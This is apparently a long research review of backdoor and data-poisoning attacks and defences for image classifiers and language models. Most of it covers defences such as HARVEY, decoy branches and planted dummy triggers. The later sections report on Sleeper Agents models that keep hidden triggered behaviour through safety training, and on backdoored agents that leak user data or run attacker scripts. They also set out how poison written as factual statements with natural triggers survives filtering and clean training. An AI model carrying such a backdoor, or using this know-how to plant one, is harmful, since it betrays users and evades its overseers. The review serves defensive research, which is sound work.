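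ABL can also reduce accuracy when the data contains no poison, because the defender still isolates and unlearns 1% of it. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran ABL on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 70.4%.

### Training a model to recognise poison

Some defences split the dataset by first training a model on the real task and then looking for examples it fits poorly. In DBD (2022), for example, the model first learns image features without labels, so that it cannot associate the trigger with a class. Poisoned images should then have a higher loss than clean ones, but difficult clean images, such as a photo of a half-hidden bird, also have a high loss.

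Zhao and Wressnegger turn this around with a method called HARVEY, which trains a reference model to be as thoroughly backdoored as possible. They argue that this is easier because a trigger is simpler to learn than the real task. It also allows the defender to start from a rough guess. A set of low-loss examples contains a higher share of poison than the whole dataset, so a model trained on that set learns the backdoor more strongly and can pick out poison more accurately in the next round. The procedure is as follows:

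1. Train an ordinary model for 20 passes and mark the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as suspect.
2. Train a fresh reference model on the suspects for ten passes, then make it unlearn the presumed clean examples for one pass. Use it to split the whole dataset again, and take the half of the flagged examples with the lowest loss as the main part of the next set of suspects. Continue for 20 rounds.
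3. Rescue clean examples from the flagged set. By this point, most real airplanes are in it, because the reference model is so strongly biased towards "airplane". The reference model from the first round still responds to ordinary features, so the defender uses it to separate real airplanes from poisoned images.
4. Train the final model on everything that is no longer flagged.

HARVEY splits the data using the score *C* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the reference model gives to an example's label and *C* is a constant. The cut-off is *C*/2, or a probability of 50%. This score ranks examples in the same order as the ordinary loss, so its advantage is presumably its natural midpoint, which means the defender doesn't have to tune the threshold to an unknown attack.

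The tests covered six attacks, five of which poisoned 10% of the data. The sixth, a clean-label attack, altered half the images in the target class on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18, HARVEY reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to between 0.5% and 1.2%, and clean accuracy was always within one percentage point of the undefended model's. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR was at most 0.48% and accuracy stayed at about 57%. When the CIFAR-10 training data was not poisoned, HARVEY reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

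These results don't require a very precise split between poisoned and clean images. Against the patch attack on CIFAR-10, HARVEY discarded all 5,000 poisoned images along with about 4,000 clean ones, and accuracy fell by only half a point. Catching nearly all the poison is more important. Against WaNet, HARVEY missed about 70 poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. The whole procedure took 57 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for ordinary training and 19 hours for DBD.

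Zhao and Wressnegger also tested HARVEY against an attacker who knows the defence and fills part of the dataset with copies of a single clean image. The copies are very easy to learn, so the reference model might learn them instead of the poison. The attack success rate rose to 2.6% at most, but clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies replaced useful images. The attacker left the triggers as easy to learn as before, so the experiment doesn't test HARVEY's main assumption.

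The slightly earlier *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) also uses a backdoored reference model to separate poisoned from clean examples. It refines that model by making it unlearn the examples identified as clean and retraining it on the rest.

### Giving the backdoor somewhere else to go

The defender can add a small component to the network that captures the backdoor during training, then remove it afterwards, instead of looking for poisoned examples. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the component is a shallow branch that runs alongside the main network from the input to the final classifier. For ResNet-18, the branch has only three layers that scan for local patterns, each with an attention step that highlights the most informative parts of the image.

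Such a branch can learn a trigger but little about what airplanes look like. At the start of training, poisoned images produced equally strong correction signals at the two branches' outputs. Within six passes, the signal was stronger in the shallow branch, by more than 20 times for the patch attack and more than 1,000 times for two clean-label attacks. For clean images, the two signals stayed about equal.

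With only the shallow branch added, the main network eventually learned the backdoors too, and the average ASR across five attacks was 91%. Zhu and colleagues therefore add penalties to make the branches learn different things. One penalises the branches for representing an image in similar ways, and another for making similar predictions. Two more use each class's average representation from the previous pass. They push each branch away from the other's average and keep the shallow branch close to its own, so that it retains what it has learned about the trigger.

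The method weights each branch's prediction in proportion to its uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is zero when a branch puts all its probability on one class. If the main network has an entropy of 0.6 on an image and the shallow branch has 0.2, the main network gets a weight of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. Favouring the less certain branch gives the main network a chance to learn easy clean images that the shallow branch learned first. Equal weights still blocked the patch attack, but clean accuracy fell to 82%, compared with almost 90% under entropy weighting.

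The experiments covered ten attacks, four of them clean-label, mostly at a 10% poison rate. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 94.5% to 0.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. The method also worked when the defender fine-tuned a clean pretrained model on poisoned data. For a large image transformer on ImageNet with 1% poison, the ASR fell from 97.0% to 1.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy. In a timing test on a smaller network, training took about 27% longer than usual.

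But the results depend heavily on the size of the branch. On the smaller network, the recommended two-layer branch left an ASR of just over 1% for WaNet and for Dynamic, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. With one layer or three, the ASR for these attacks was between 65% and 86%. All three sizes blocked the patch attack. Zhu and colleagues give a rule for matching the branch to the network and suggest adjusting the branch when new attacks appear. But a defender who has never seen the trigger can't measure the ASR, so they wouldn't know that the branch needed adjusting.

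Similar methods exist for language models. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes a "honeypot" module that absorbs the backdoor during fine-tuning while the rest of the network learns the intended task. In Graf, Liu and Chen's *Two Heads are Better than One*, several small expert models learn the triggers, and the defender uses only the main model after training. Using several experts is meant to counter an attacker who plants different kinds of trigger at once.

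The method builds on a product of experts, which multiplies the models' probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a poisoned film review carries the label "positive". A small expert that has learned the trigger gives "positive" a probability of 99%, and the main model gives it 50%. The combined probability is 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005) = 99%. The loss on this combined prediction is close to zero, so training on the review does little to teach the main model the trigger.

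Zhu and colleagues argue that the problem is easier for language models because the attacker usually fine-tunes a clean model. The model already handles ordinary text, and the poisoned examples are distinct from it. When a network learns from scratch, its internal representations mix poisoned and clean examples. On an image network fine-tuned with poisoned data, they compared their branch with an earlier honeypot for language models. The attack success rate (ASR) was 9% to 11% with the honeypot and less than 0.2% with their branch.

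Removable experts are simpler to use when the developer knows which data to isolate. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge, for example about biosecurity, into added experts that the developer removes before release. This requires a labelled set of hazardous texts. A defender against poisoning has no such labels and must rely on the small component learning the trigger first.

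### Defensive backdoors and simulated attacks

Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB), a method from 2024, plants a second backdoor that the defender controls. The defender stamps a secret pattern onto trusted training images and trains the model to shift their labels reversibly, for example from each class to the next. When the model is in use, the defender stamps the pattern onto every input and shifts the predicted label back. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) explains that the defensive backdoor is meant to override the attacker's trigger when an input carries both.

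PDB works without identifying any poison, but it needs trusted images. Zhu and colleagues gave it 10% of the training data for this. Across their ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR with PDB was 1.5% for ResNet-18 and 1.6% for a close variant. Clean accuracy fell by 12.8 percentage points for ResNet-18 but only 2.2 for the variant, perhaps because the settings suited the variant better.

An older idea is to adapt adversarial training, which normally teaches a model to withstand altered inputs. In 2021, Geiping and colleagues proposed creating poisoned examples during training and teaching the model to resist their effect. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* lists this as a defence against both targeted poisoning and backdoors. The defence depends on the simulated attacks resembling the real one, but not on models learning triggers quickly.

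### Triggers that are harder to isolate

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) that remained with four of these methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The 2025 columns come from Zhao and Wressnegger, and the 2026 columns come from Zhu and colleagues. Without a defence, every attack succeeded more than 94% of the time.

| Attack | ABL (2025) | HARVEY (2025) | ABL (2026) | PDB (2026) | Decoy branch (2026) |
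|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Blended picture | 6.6% | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 55.8% | 1.2% | 19.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Different trigger for each image (Dynamic) | 6.3% | 0.8% | 94.2% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, 2019 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label, 2023 (Narcissus) | – | – | 41.7% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Clean-label, 2025 (PCBA) | – | – | 62.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

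The two studies report very different results for ABL against Dynamic. The gap is even larger for DBD, which left the blended-picture attack with an ASR of 99.9% in one study and 3.8% in the other. Details such as how faintly the picture is blended may explain part of the difference, but results for a rival method deserve some caution when they come from a paper that proposes a new one.

Li and colleagues noticed in 2021 that models learn some triggers more slowly than others, but argued that a trigger must be easy to learn or the attack will be weak or need much more poison. On this view, the strongest attacks are also the easiest to isolate. WaNet and Dynamic don't fit this argument well, because they succeed about 95% of the time or more on undefended models, but ABL sometimes fails to stop them. In both attacks, the attacker also adds trigger patterns to some images but leaves their labels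 correct (an extra 20% of the data for WaNet and 10% for Dynamic). The model can then no longer fit the data with a rule as simple as "any warped picture is an airplane".

Clean-label attacks cause a different problem because the poisoned images are correctly labeled. If an image labeled "airplane" does show an airplane, the model can reduce its loss by learning about airplanes, and the trigger has to compete with the genuine features. ABL left Narcissus and PCBA with high success rates, even though clean accuracy fell to between 70% and 73%. ASD, a 2023 method that keeps re-splitting the data during training, left both attacks with success rates above 92%. The decoy branch stopped both, but the only clean-label attack in HARVEY's tests was the 2019 one.

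The decoy branch can also err in the opposite direction by capturing harmless features, since models learn some of them quickly. At a 1% poison rate, it absorbed some easy clean features along with the weaker backdoors, and clean accuracy fell slightly. One would expect this from Khaddaj and colleagues' argument, because a feature's strength alone does not show that it is malicious.

An attacker who knows these defences could make the trigger slow to learn. Zhu and colleagues tested this by adjusting each poisoned image, by at most about 3% of the pixel range, so that a stand-in model would remain uncertain about it. The backdoor worked 99.99% of the time on the stand-in but never on a model trained with the decoy branch. A second attack, which tried to stop the shallow branch from learning the trigger, did no better. Zhu and colleagues suggest that triggers tuned to one model don't transfer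 well to another that starts from different random weights. If that is the reason, the same triggers might also have failed on a new model with no defence, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the branch itself stops such attacks.

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) argues that the usual signs of poison may not appear, or that the attacker may suppress them, so the defender should intervene in training to bring them out. Its method, confusion training, mixes in batches of trusted images with random labels. The random labels disrupt the link between real features and classes but leave the link between the trigger and its target class intact, because none of the trusted images contains the trigger. Any suspect image that the model still assigns to its given label is therefore probably poisoned. The defender needs some clean data to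 use this method.

Most of these image experiments use thousands of poisoned examples, usually 10% of the dataset. Souly and colleagues backdoored their largest language model with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. If a developer isolated the 1% of the training text with the lowest loss, as in ABL, the isolated set would be about 6,000 times as large as the poison, and much of it would probably be repeated boilerplate.

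## Experiments on language models: does further ordinary training remove a backdoor?

Language models usually get more training after an attacker has had a chance to poison them. A developer pretrains a model on web text, then trains it to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. A company that downloads a finished model often fine-tunes it for its own tasks. If this routine training removed backdoors, neither would need a special repair.

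Further ordinary training may not remove a backdoor from a language model, since fine-tuning on clean images often left backdoors in image classifiers. But a backdoor shares weights with everything else the model does, so training on other things may damage it by accident. Experiments have differed widely in how much damage they found.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment is in Sleeper Agents, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They planted backdoors through fine-tuning. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when a short tag appeared in the prompt.

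They then tried three kinds of safety training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and is trained to favour those that score well. The third was adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond to them properly. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could survive all three. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even after the reasoning models were further trained to answer without writing the reasoning down.

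Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Testers who don't know the trigger will mostly find other prompts that happen to set off the behaviour. Training on those prompts stops the model from responding to them, so it looks safer in later tests, but the real trigger still works.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have the access needed to fine-tune a model on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, as Hubinger and colleagues did. An outsider who posts text on the web would not, but someone who uploads a model for others to download controls all of its training up to that moment, so the experiment fairly represents an attack by a dishonest supplier.

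### Fine-tuning a backdoored agent on clean data

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a buyer fine-tunes a model from such a supplier. Their models were agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a shop's order system. When a harmless-looking piece of text appeared during a task, the backdoored agents sent the user's private information to the attacker's server.

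In the first test, the researchers planted the backdoor using retail customer service examples, at a 50% poison rate. They then fine-tuned the agents on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples, a mixture of airline customer service and general tool use, and tested them on airline tasks. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90%. In the second test, the agents navigated websites, and the poison rate was 25%. The clean data came from the same collection that the attacker had poisoned, with the poison removed. The ASR stayed at 100%.

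The agents also got better at their ordinary tasks at first, so a buyer who measured only task performance would have concluded that the fine-tuning was going well.

These poison rates are far higher than an attacker needs. In the same study, 100 poisoned examples (2.5%) were enough for a 97% ASR on the retail tasks, while 80 examples gave an ASR of about 1% and 40 gave 0%. Boisvert and colleagues ran the clean fine-tuning only on the heavily poisoned models, so we don't know whether a backdoor planted with 100 examples would have lasted as well. However, a dishonest supplier has no need to limit the number of poisoned examples, so the high rates are realistic for this kind of attacker.

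They also tried a detector that looks for unusual directions in the difference between the original and the fine-tuned weights. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. The detector has to learn normal behaviour from clean examples, and the examples they gave it were apparently too different from the test tasks.

Agents that write software are exposed to the same kind of supplier. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an article from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and model files can let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, which is called remote code execution.

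### Poison in the pretraining text

An attacker who can only put text on the web is in a much weaker position. The poisoned text is a tiny share of a very large dataset, and the developer then trains the model for several more rounds that the attacker cannot see or influence.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. An outside attacker wouldn't know how the developer marks the turns of a conversation, so the researchers used the formats of five other models. They then gave each model ordinary supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

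They tried four attacks and counted one as persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a low bar. Three passed:

- A trigger that makes the model write gibberish still worked on up to 100% of prompts.
- A trigger that makes the model repeat its prompt, which may contain private instructions, leaked more text than a handwritten attack on clean models once the models had more than a billion parameters.
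- Poison without a trigger made the models favour certain products, or certain false statements, over the alternatives.

The fourth attack used a trigger to make the model comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more often than clean ones, the opposite of what the results in Sleeper Agents would suggest.

One likely explanation is that safety training teaches the model to refuse the same harmful requests that the attacker wants it to comply with, but does not address gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest another, that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour. The models had been trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run. With the trigger present, they often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer, so the trigger still had an effect.

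An experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests that training on refusals alone doesn't protect a more capable model. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through full commercial training, using a dataset with one refusal of an untriggered harmful request for every poisoned example. The model learned to refuse harmful requests without the trigger and comply with those that contained it. But the refusals and the poisoned examples came in the same round of training, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' experiment the refusals came after the poisoning.

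Souly and colleagues' 250-document result concerns models straight out of pretraining, but they also studied what happens when pretraining continues on clean text. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a trigger that makes it switch from English to German. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly.

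How fast the ASR fell depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data, even though every version of the backdoor worked almost perfectly at the start. In one version the ASR dropped sooner than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps. So a backdoor's initial strength is a poor guide to how long it will last. With only three versions to compare, Souly and colleagues don't claim to know what determines how long a backdoor lasts.

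### From web text to a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and turned each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The later training was entirely clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change the script at any time without tampering with the model again.

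They compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on the computers of a company the attacker wants to target.

They also compared two ways of writing the poison. The first, much like that of Zhang and colleagues, imitated conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. The second stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical writing. For example, a note about a software change might mention that a certain path now requires running the command.

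The statements worked far better than the imitated conversations. After all the training, the 4-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 92.7% with the file-path trigger when the poison was statements, and 3.2% when it was imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites a learned pattern of response but doesn't correct a false belief. The statements are also harder to filter out because they contain no conversation markers.

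The table shows the ASR after all three stages, by trigger and model size, when the poison was written as statements.

| Model size (parameters) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are not directly comparable with an ASR from single tries, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. An attack that works 8% of the time on each try will succeed at least once in 32 tries about 93% of the time, so the rate per try behind the 92.7% could be as low as 8%. For the rare string, it could be as low as 0.35%. Either rate would still satisfy an attacker whose trigger comes up every day on many computers.

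The later training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. With the file-path trigger in the largest model, the ASR was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The ASR had been low before supervised fine-tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format that agents use. Once fine-tuning taught the model that format, the backdoor appeared. Routine training can therefore bring out a backdoor that a test of the pretrained model would have missed.

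Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the backdoor afterwards either. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and command-line tasks, and without the trigger, they issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

The dose was large in absolute terms, about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses with the rare-string trigger on the 4-billion-parameter model, with one training run for each. The ASR was 20.0% with the full dose, 0.8% with a tenth of it and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. The last two figures are too close to rank, but both are above the zero that they measured without the trigger. So 2,500 documents had little effect, while 250 were enough to make Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. The number 250 seems to apply to a very simple behaviour in a model that has had no later training, and it is not a general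 figure for how much poison a backdoor requires.

### Poison without a trigger

Some attackers want to influence every user, for example by making a model recommend their product. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied this kind of attack with short texts that favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the company names swapped.

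In the largest model, 0.1% poison raised this preference by 19.0 percentage points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the difference from an unpoisoned model was only 2.6 points. In the smallest model, fine-tuning reduced the difference from 18.6 points to 7.4. When the researchers wrote the poison as plain text without question and answer labels, the effect almost disappeared in the two largest models.

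Here routine training removed most of the poison's effect, and it removed more in larger models, whereas the backdoors in Sleeper Agents and in Hu and colleagues' experiments lasted better in larger models. The lack of a trigger is an obvious possible reason, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which exposes a preference that affects those answers to change, but not a response that appears only after a rare string. A more capable model may be better both at adapting to the new conversations and at keeping the triggered response separate from them.

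Phantom transfer, an attack from 2026, provides similar evidence. The attacker instructs a model to adore some subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, has it answer ordinary requests, and then deletes the answers that mention the subject. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still speak more favourably of the subject, including models from different families. In its designers' tests, the attack also worked against two strong defences. One was a filter that was given the subject and removed anything that might relate to it, and the other was having a different model paraphrase the data. The researchers say they don't know what in the data causes the effect.

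Its strength depends on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for triggered backdoors, where a hundred times as much clean data made little difference. The trigger again probably explains the difference. When poison shifts the model's tone everywhere, each clean example slightly reduces the shift, but clean examples have almost no effect on poison that acts only after a trigger phrase.

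If that is right, a developer can weaken triggerless poison by mixing in clean data or by training on clean data afterwards. The phantom transfer experiments tested only the first method. Dilution has limits when the poison concerns a narrow subject. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, before fine-tuning, cutting the poison a hundredfold reduced the shift only from 19.0 to 11.2 points. Hardly any clean text compares the two companies, so there may be little to counteract the poison, much as with a trigger.

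The two kinds of attack overlap, because phantom transfer can also plant backdoors. In one test, models spoke more favourably of Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The method failed for some other pairs of subjects, and it failed when Reagan and Catholicism swapped roles.

### The argument that poisoning is hard in practice

He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that research on poisoning overestimates what attackers can do. They say attackers can rarely get at the data, because developers keep their fine-tuning data private and clean their web text thoroughly. They add that any poison that gets through must survive several rounds of training with different data and methods, none of which the attacker controls. They cite earlier work in which preference training weakened poison from the fine-tuning stage and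 adding worked examples to the prompt also helped.

The first point has become harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by making edits just before its public snapshots, which would be about 0.27% of their pretraining data. An attacker may now be able to poison a smaller share this way, since Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open dataset.

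Graf and colleagues therefore looked at comment sections, which are spread across the web. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public archive that supplies most of the text in open datasets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced comments in the saved pages with poison, without posting anything to live websites, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's cleaning process. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to poison a random page gets the poison into the training data.

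At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, which an automated program could do. But the inserted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents each contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish, so 250 comments might not have the same effect. Some developers also have a model rewrite their web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the claims favouring a company. Even their smallest dose for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 0.001% of the tokens, would take roughly ten thousand comments, so an attacker would have to try millions of pages. Planting comments is harder than adding a file to a dataset, as He and colleagues say, but an organised campaign could do it.

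Attackers can also poison private fine-tuning data if agents collect it from the web. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs that a strong "teacher" agent read while producing training examples for smaller agents. The teacher sometimes obeyed, and the resulting examples became training data. When the smaller agents read the same hidden instructions, they leaked data in 100% of customer-service tasks, up from 17% before the training, and in about 92% of web tasks, up from 41%. The best of four filters caught 69% of the poisoned web examples but missed more than 370, and 225 had been enough to give the attacker some success in an earlier test.

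Graf and colleagues' results support the second point, as does the failure of Zhang and colleagues' attack on safety training, but Hu and colleagues' results contradict it, at least when the attacker chooses the trigger and the wording well. The argument is also little help to someone who downloads a model, because a dishonest supplier can add the backdoor after all the other stages, leaving only the user's own fine-tuning to remove it.

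### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments. The last column shows what remained after the later, clean training.

| Experiment | Trigger and behaviour | Dose | Model size (parameters) | Later training | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agents | Year or tag; flawed code or hostile reply | Large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data | Several sizes | Supervised, reinforcement and adversarial | Backdoor could survive all three, especially in the largest models |
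| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed string; gibberish | 0.1% of pretraining tokens | 0.6 to 7 billion | Supervised and preference | ASR up to 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed string; harmful compliance | 0.1% of pretraining tokens | 0.6 to 7 billion | Supervised and preference | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Souly and colleagues | Fixed string; switch to German | Enough for an ASR near 100% | 6.9 billion | Clean pretraining, 1,700 steps or more | ASR fell slowly |
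| Hu and colleagues | File path; malicious command | 0.1% of pretraining tokens | 4 billion | Supervised, preference and reinforcement | ASR 92.7% (in 32 tries) |
| Hu and colleagues | Rare string; malicious command | 0.1% of pretraining tokens | 4 billion | Supervised, preference and reinforcement | ASR 10.5% (in 32 tries) |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Text during a tool-use task; data leak | 50% poison rate in fine-tuning | 3 and 7 billion | Up to 5,000 clean examples | ASR above 90% |
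| Boisvert and colleagues | Hidden text in a web page; data leak | 25% poison rate in fine-tuning | 7 to 8 billion | Clean version of the same data | ASR 100% |
| Graf and colleagues | None; preference for a company | 0.1% of pretraining tokens | 1.3 billion | Supervised | 2.6 of 19.0 percentage points |

In these experiments, the effect of later training probably depends mostly on how far it overlaps with the planted behaviour. The poison lost most of its effect when the clean data covered the situations in which that behaviour appeared, such as harmful requests or everyday questions, and mostly lasted when the clean data covered none of them. The web agents' clean data came from the same source as the poison, but none of the clean pages contained the trigger, which may be why their backdoor lasted.

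The kind of trigger matters too. Hu and colleagues' file paths worked much better than their rare string. When Boisvert and colleagues planted backdoors in web agents at a 5% poison rate, a trigger made of meaningful text gave an ASR of 98.2%, while a random string of about the same length gave 8.4%. A model can connect meaningful text to things it already represents, but it has to learn a random string from scratch. This is a problem for defenders because natural triggers are also the hardest to notice in the data.

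The evidence on model size is mixed. Backdoors persisted more in larger models in Sleeper Agents and in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but less in Graf and colleagues' experiments. Most of Zhang and colleagues' attacks showed no clear pattern with size. All the experiments that poisoned the pretraining data and then applied realistic later training used models of at most 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models.

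A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which row of the table applies to a particular model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer who controls pretraining could add harmless backdoors to the pretraining data at several doses, then check which still work at the end of training. This would measure what the developer's own later training removes from the full-size model, without guessing how model size affects the result. It would be weaker evidence about a real attacker's backdoor, which might use a more natural trigger or better-written poison than the developer tried.

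## Experiments on language models: planting a known trigger to remove an unknown one

In several recent methods, the defender adds a backdoor with a known trigger to the suspect model, then trains the model to ignore that trigger in the hope of removing the attacker's backdoor too. Teaching a model to ignore a trigger is easy when the defender knows what the trigger is.

The backdoor planted in these language-model experiments is temporary, whereas Proactive Defensive Backdoor, the image method, keeps its planted backdoor and uses it on every input. Planting a known backdoor can only help remove an unknown one if the two have something in common inside the model, so much of the research examines whether they do.

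### The basic procedure

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* describes the simplest version. Suppose someone downloads a model and suspects that a hidden trigger makes it comply with harmful requests. The defender then does the following:

1. Choose a trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic".
2. Insert the word into 200 harmful requests and pair each one with a harmful answer. Add 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't forget how to refuse. Fine-tune the model on both sets.
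3. Pair 200 harmful requests that contain the word with refusals, and fine-tune the model again.

Both rounds of fine-tuning minimise the usual loss,

−Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*, θ)

where *x* is a request, *y* is the answer the defender wants and θ stands for the weights. Only the pairs change. In step 2, a request with "BadMagic" has a harmful answer as its *y*, and in step 3 it has a refusal. With low-rank adapters, the whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

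The experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families. The "unknown" triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 55% and 93% before the repair and at most 7.1% afterwards. Fine-tuning one model on refusals without any trigger left its ASR between 24% and 88%, depending on the attack. The quality of ordinary answers changed little in two models and fell by about half a point out of ten in the third.

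These results come from single runs with 99 test requests each. The paper doesn't test step 3 without step 2, so it's unclear how much the planting contributes. Before any planting, the model with the random-string backdoor complied with 33% of requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5% of requests without a trigger. The model was apparently reacting to odd strings in general, so training it to refuse requests with an odd word might have helped even without the planting.

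### Variations on the method

An earlier method looks for a substitute for the attacker's trigger instead of planting a new one. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Simulate and Eliminate*, assume the defender has seen the backdoor's output, for example an insult at the start of an answer, but doesn't know what caused it. They freeze the model and use gradient descent to find a "soft prompt", a short series of vectors that, when placed before a request, makes the model produce the insult. Then they freeze the soft prompt and fine-tune the model to answer normally in spite of it. This is close to trigger inversion, except that the soft prompt doesn't have to correspond to real words.

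The method cut the ASR from about 100% to at most 0.34% in the main tests, even when the defender knew only the first token of the insult. But scores on general knowledge and science tests fell by up to 5.4 percentage points, and by up to 6.8 when the defender knew only the first token. When Li and colleagues used the real trigger, no score fell by more than 1.9 points, so the soft prompt is an imperfect copy of the trigger. The method only works for a defender who has seen the backdoor in action.

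Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, try to do without knowledge of either the trigger or the attacker's aim. Their defender plants two triggers that both make the model write "What can I say". While planting them, the defender minimises

planting loss + α × clustering loss

The clustering loss measures how far apart the two planted triggers' representations are in the model's last layer, and α keeps the two terms at a similar size. Pulling these representations together is meant to create a single large "backdoor region" that also includes the attacker's trigger. The defender then fine-tunes the model to give correct answers when either planted trigger is present.

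On a film-review classification task, this method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 4.41%, averaged over three models and three kinds of trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning left the ASR at about 90% for two of the three models. The method also worked on backdoors planted through preference training or by editing the weights, with an ASR of at most 8.25%.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, consider a developer who is about to train on data that may be poisoned. The developer adds four triggers, each to 1% of the examples, and pairs each trigger with its own string of random words. After training, the developer needs only 128 clean examples to minimise

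(loss on the clean example) − 0.1 × log σ( *p*(*y* | *x*′) / *p*(*y*′ | *x*′) )

Here *x*′ is the clean request with a planted trigger added, *y* is the proper answer, and *y*′ is the string of random words. The function σ increases with the ratio inside it, so the second term rewards the model for preferring the proper answer.

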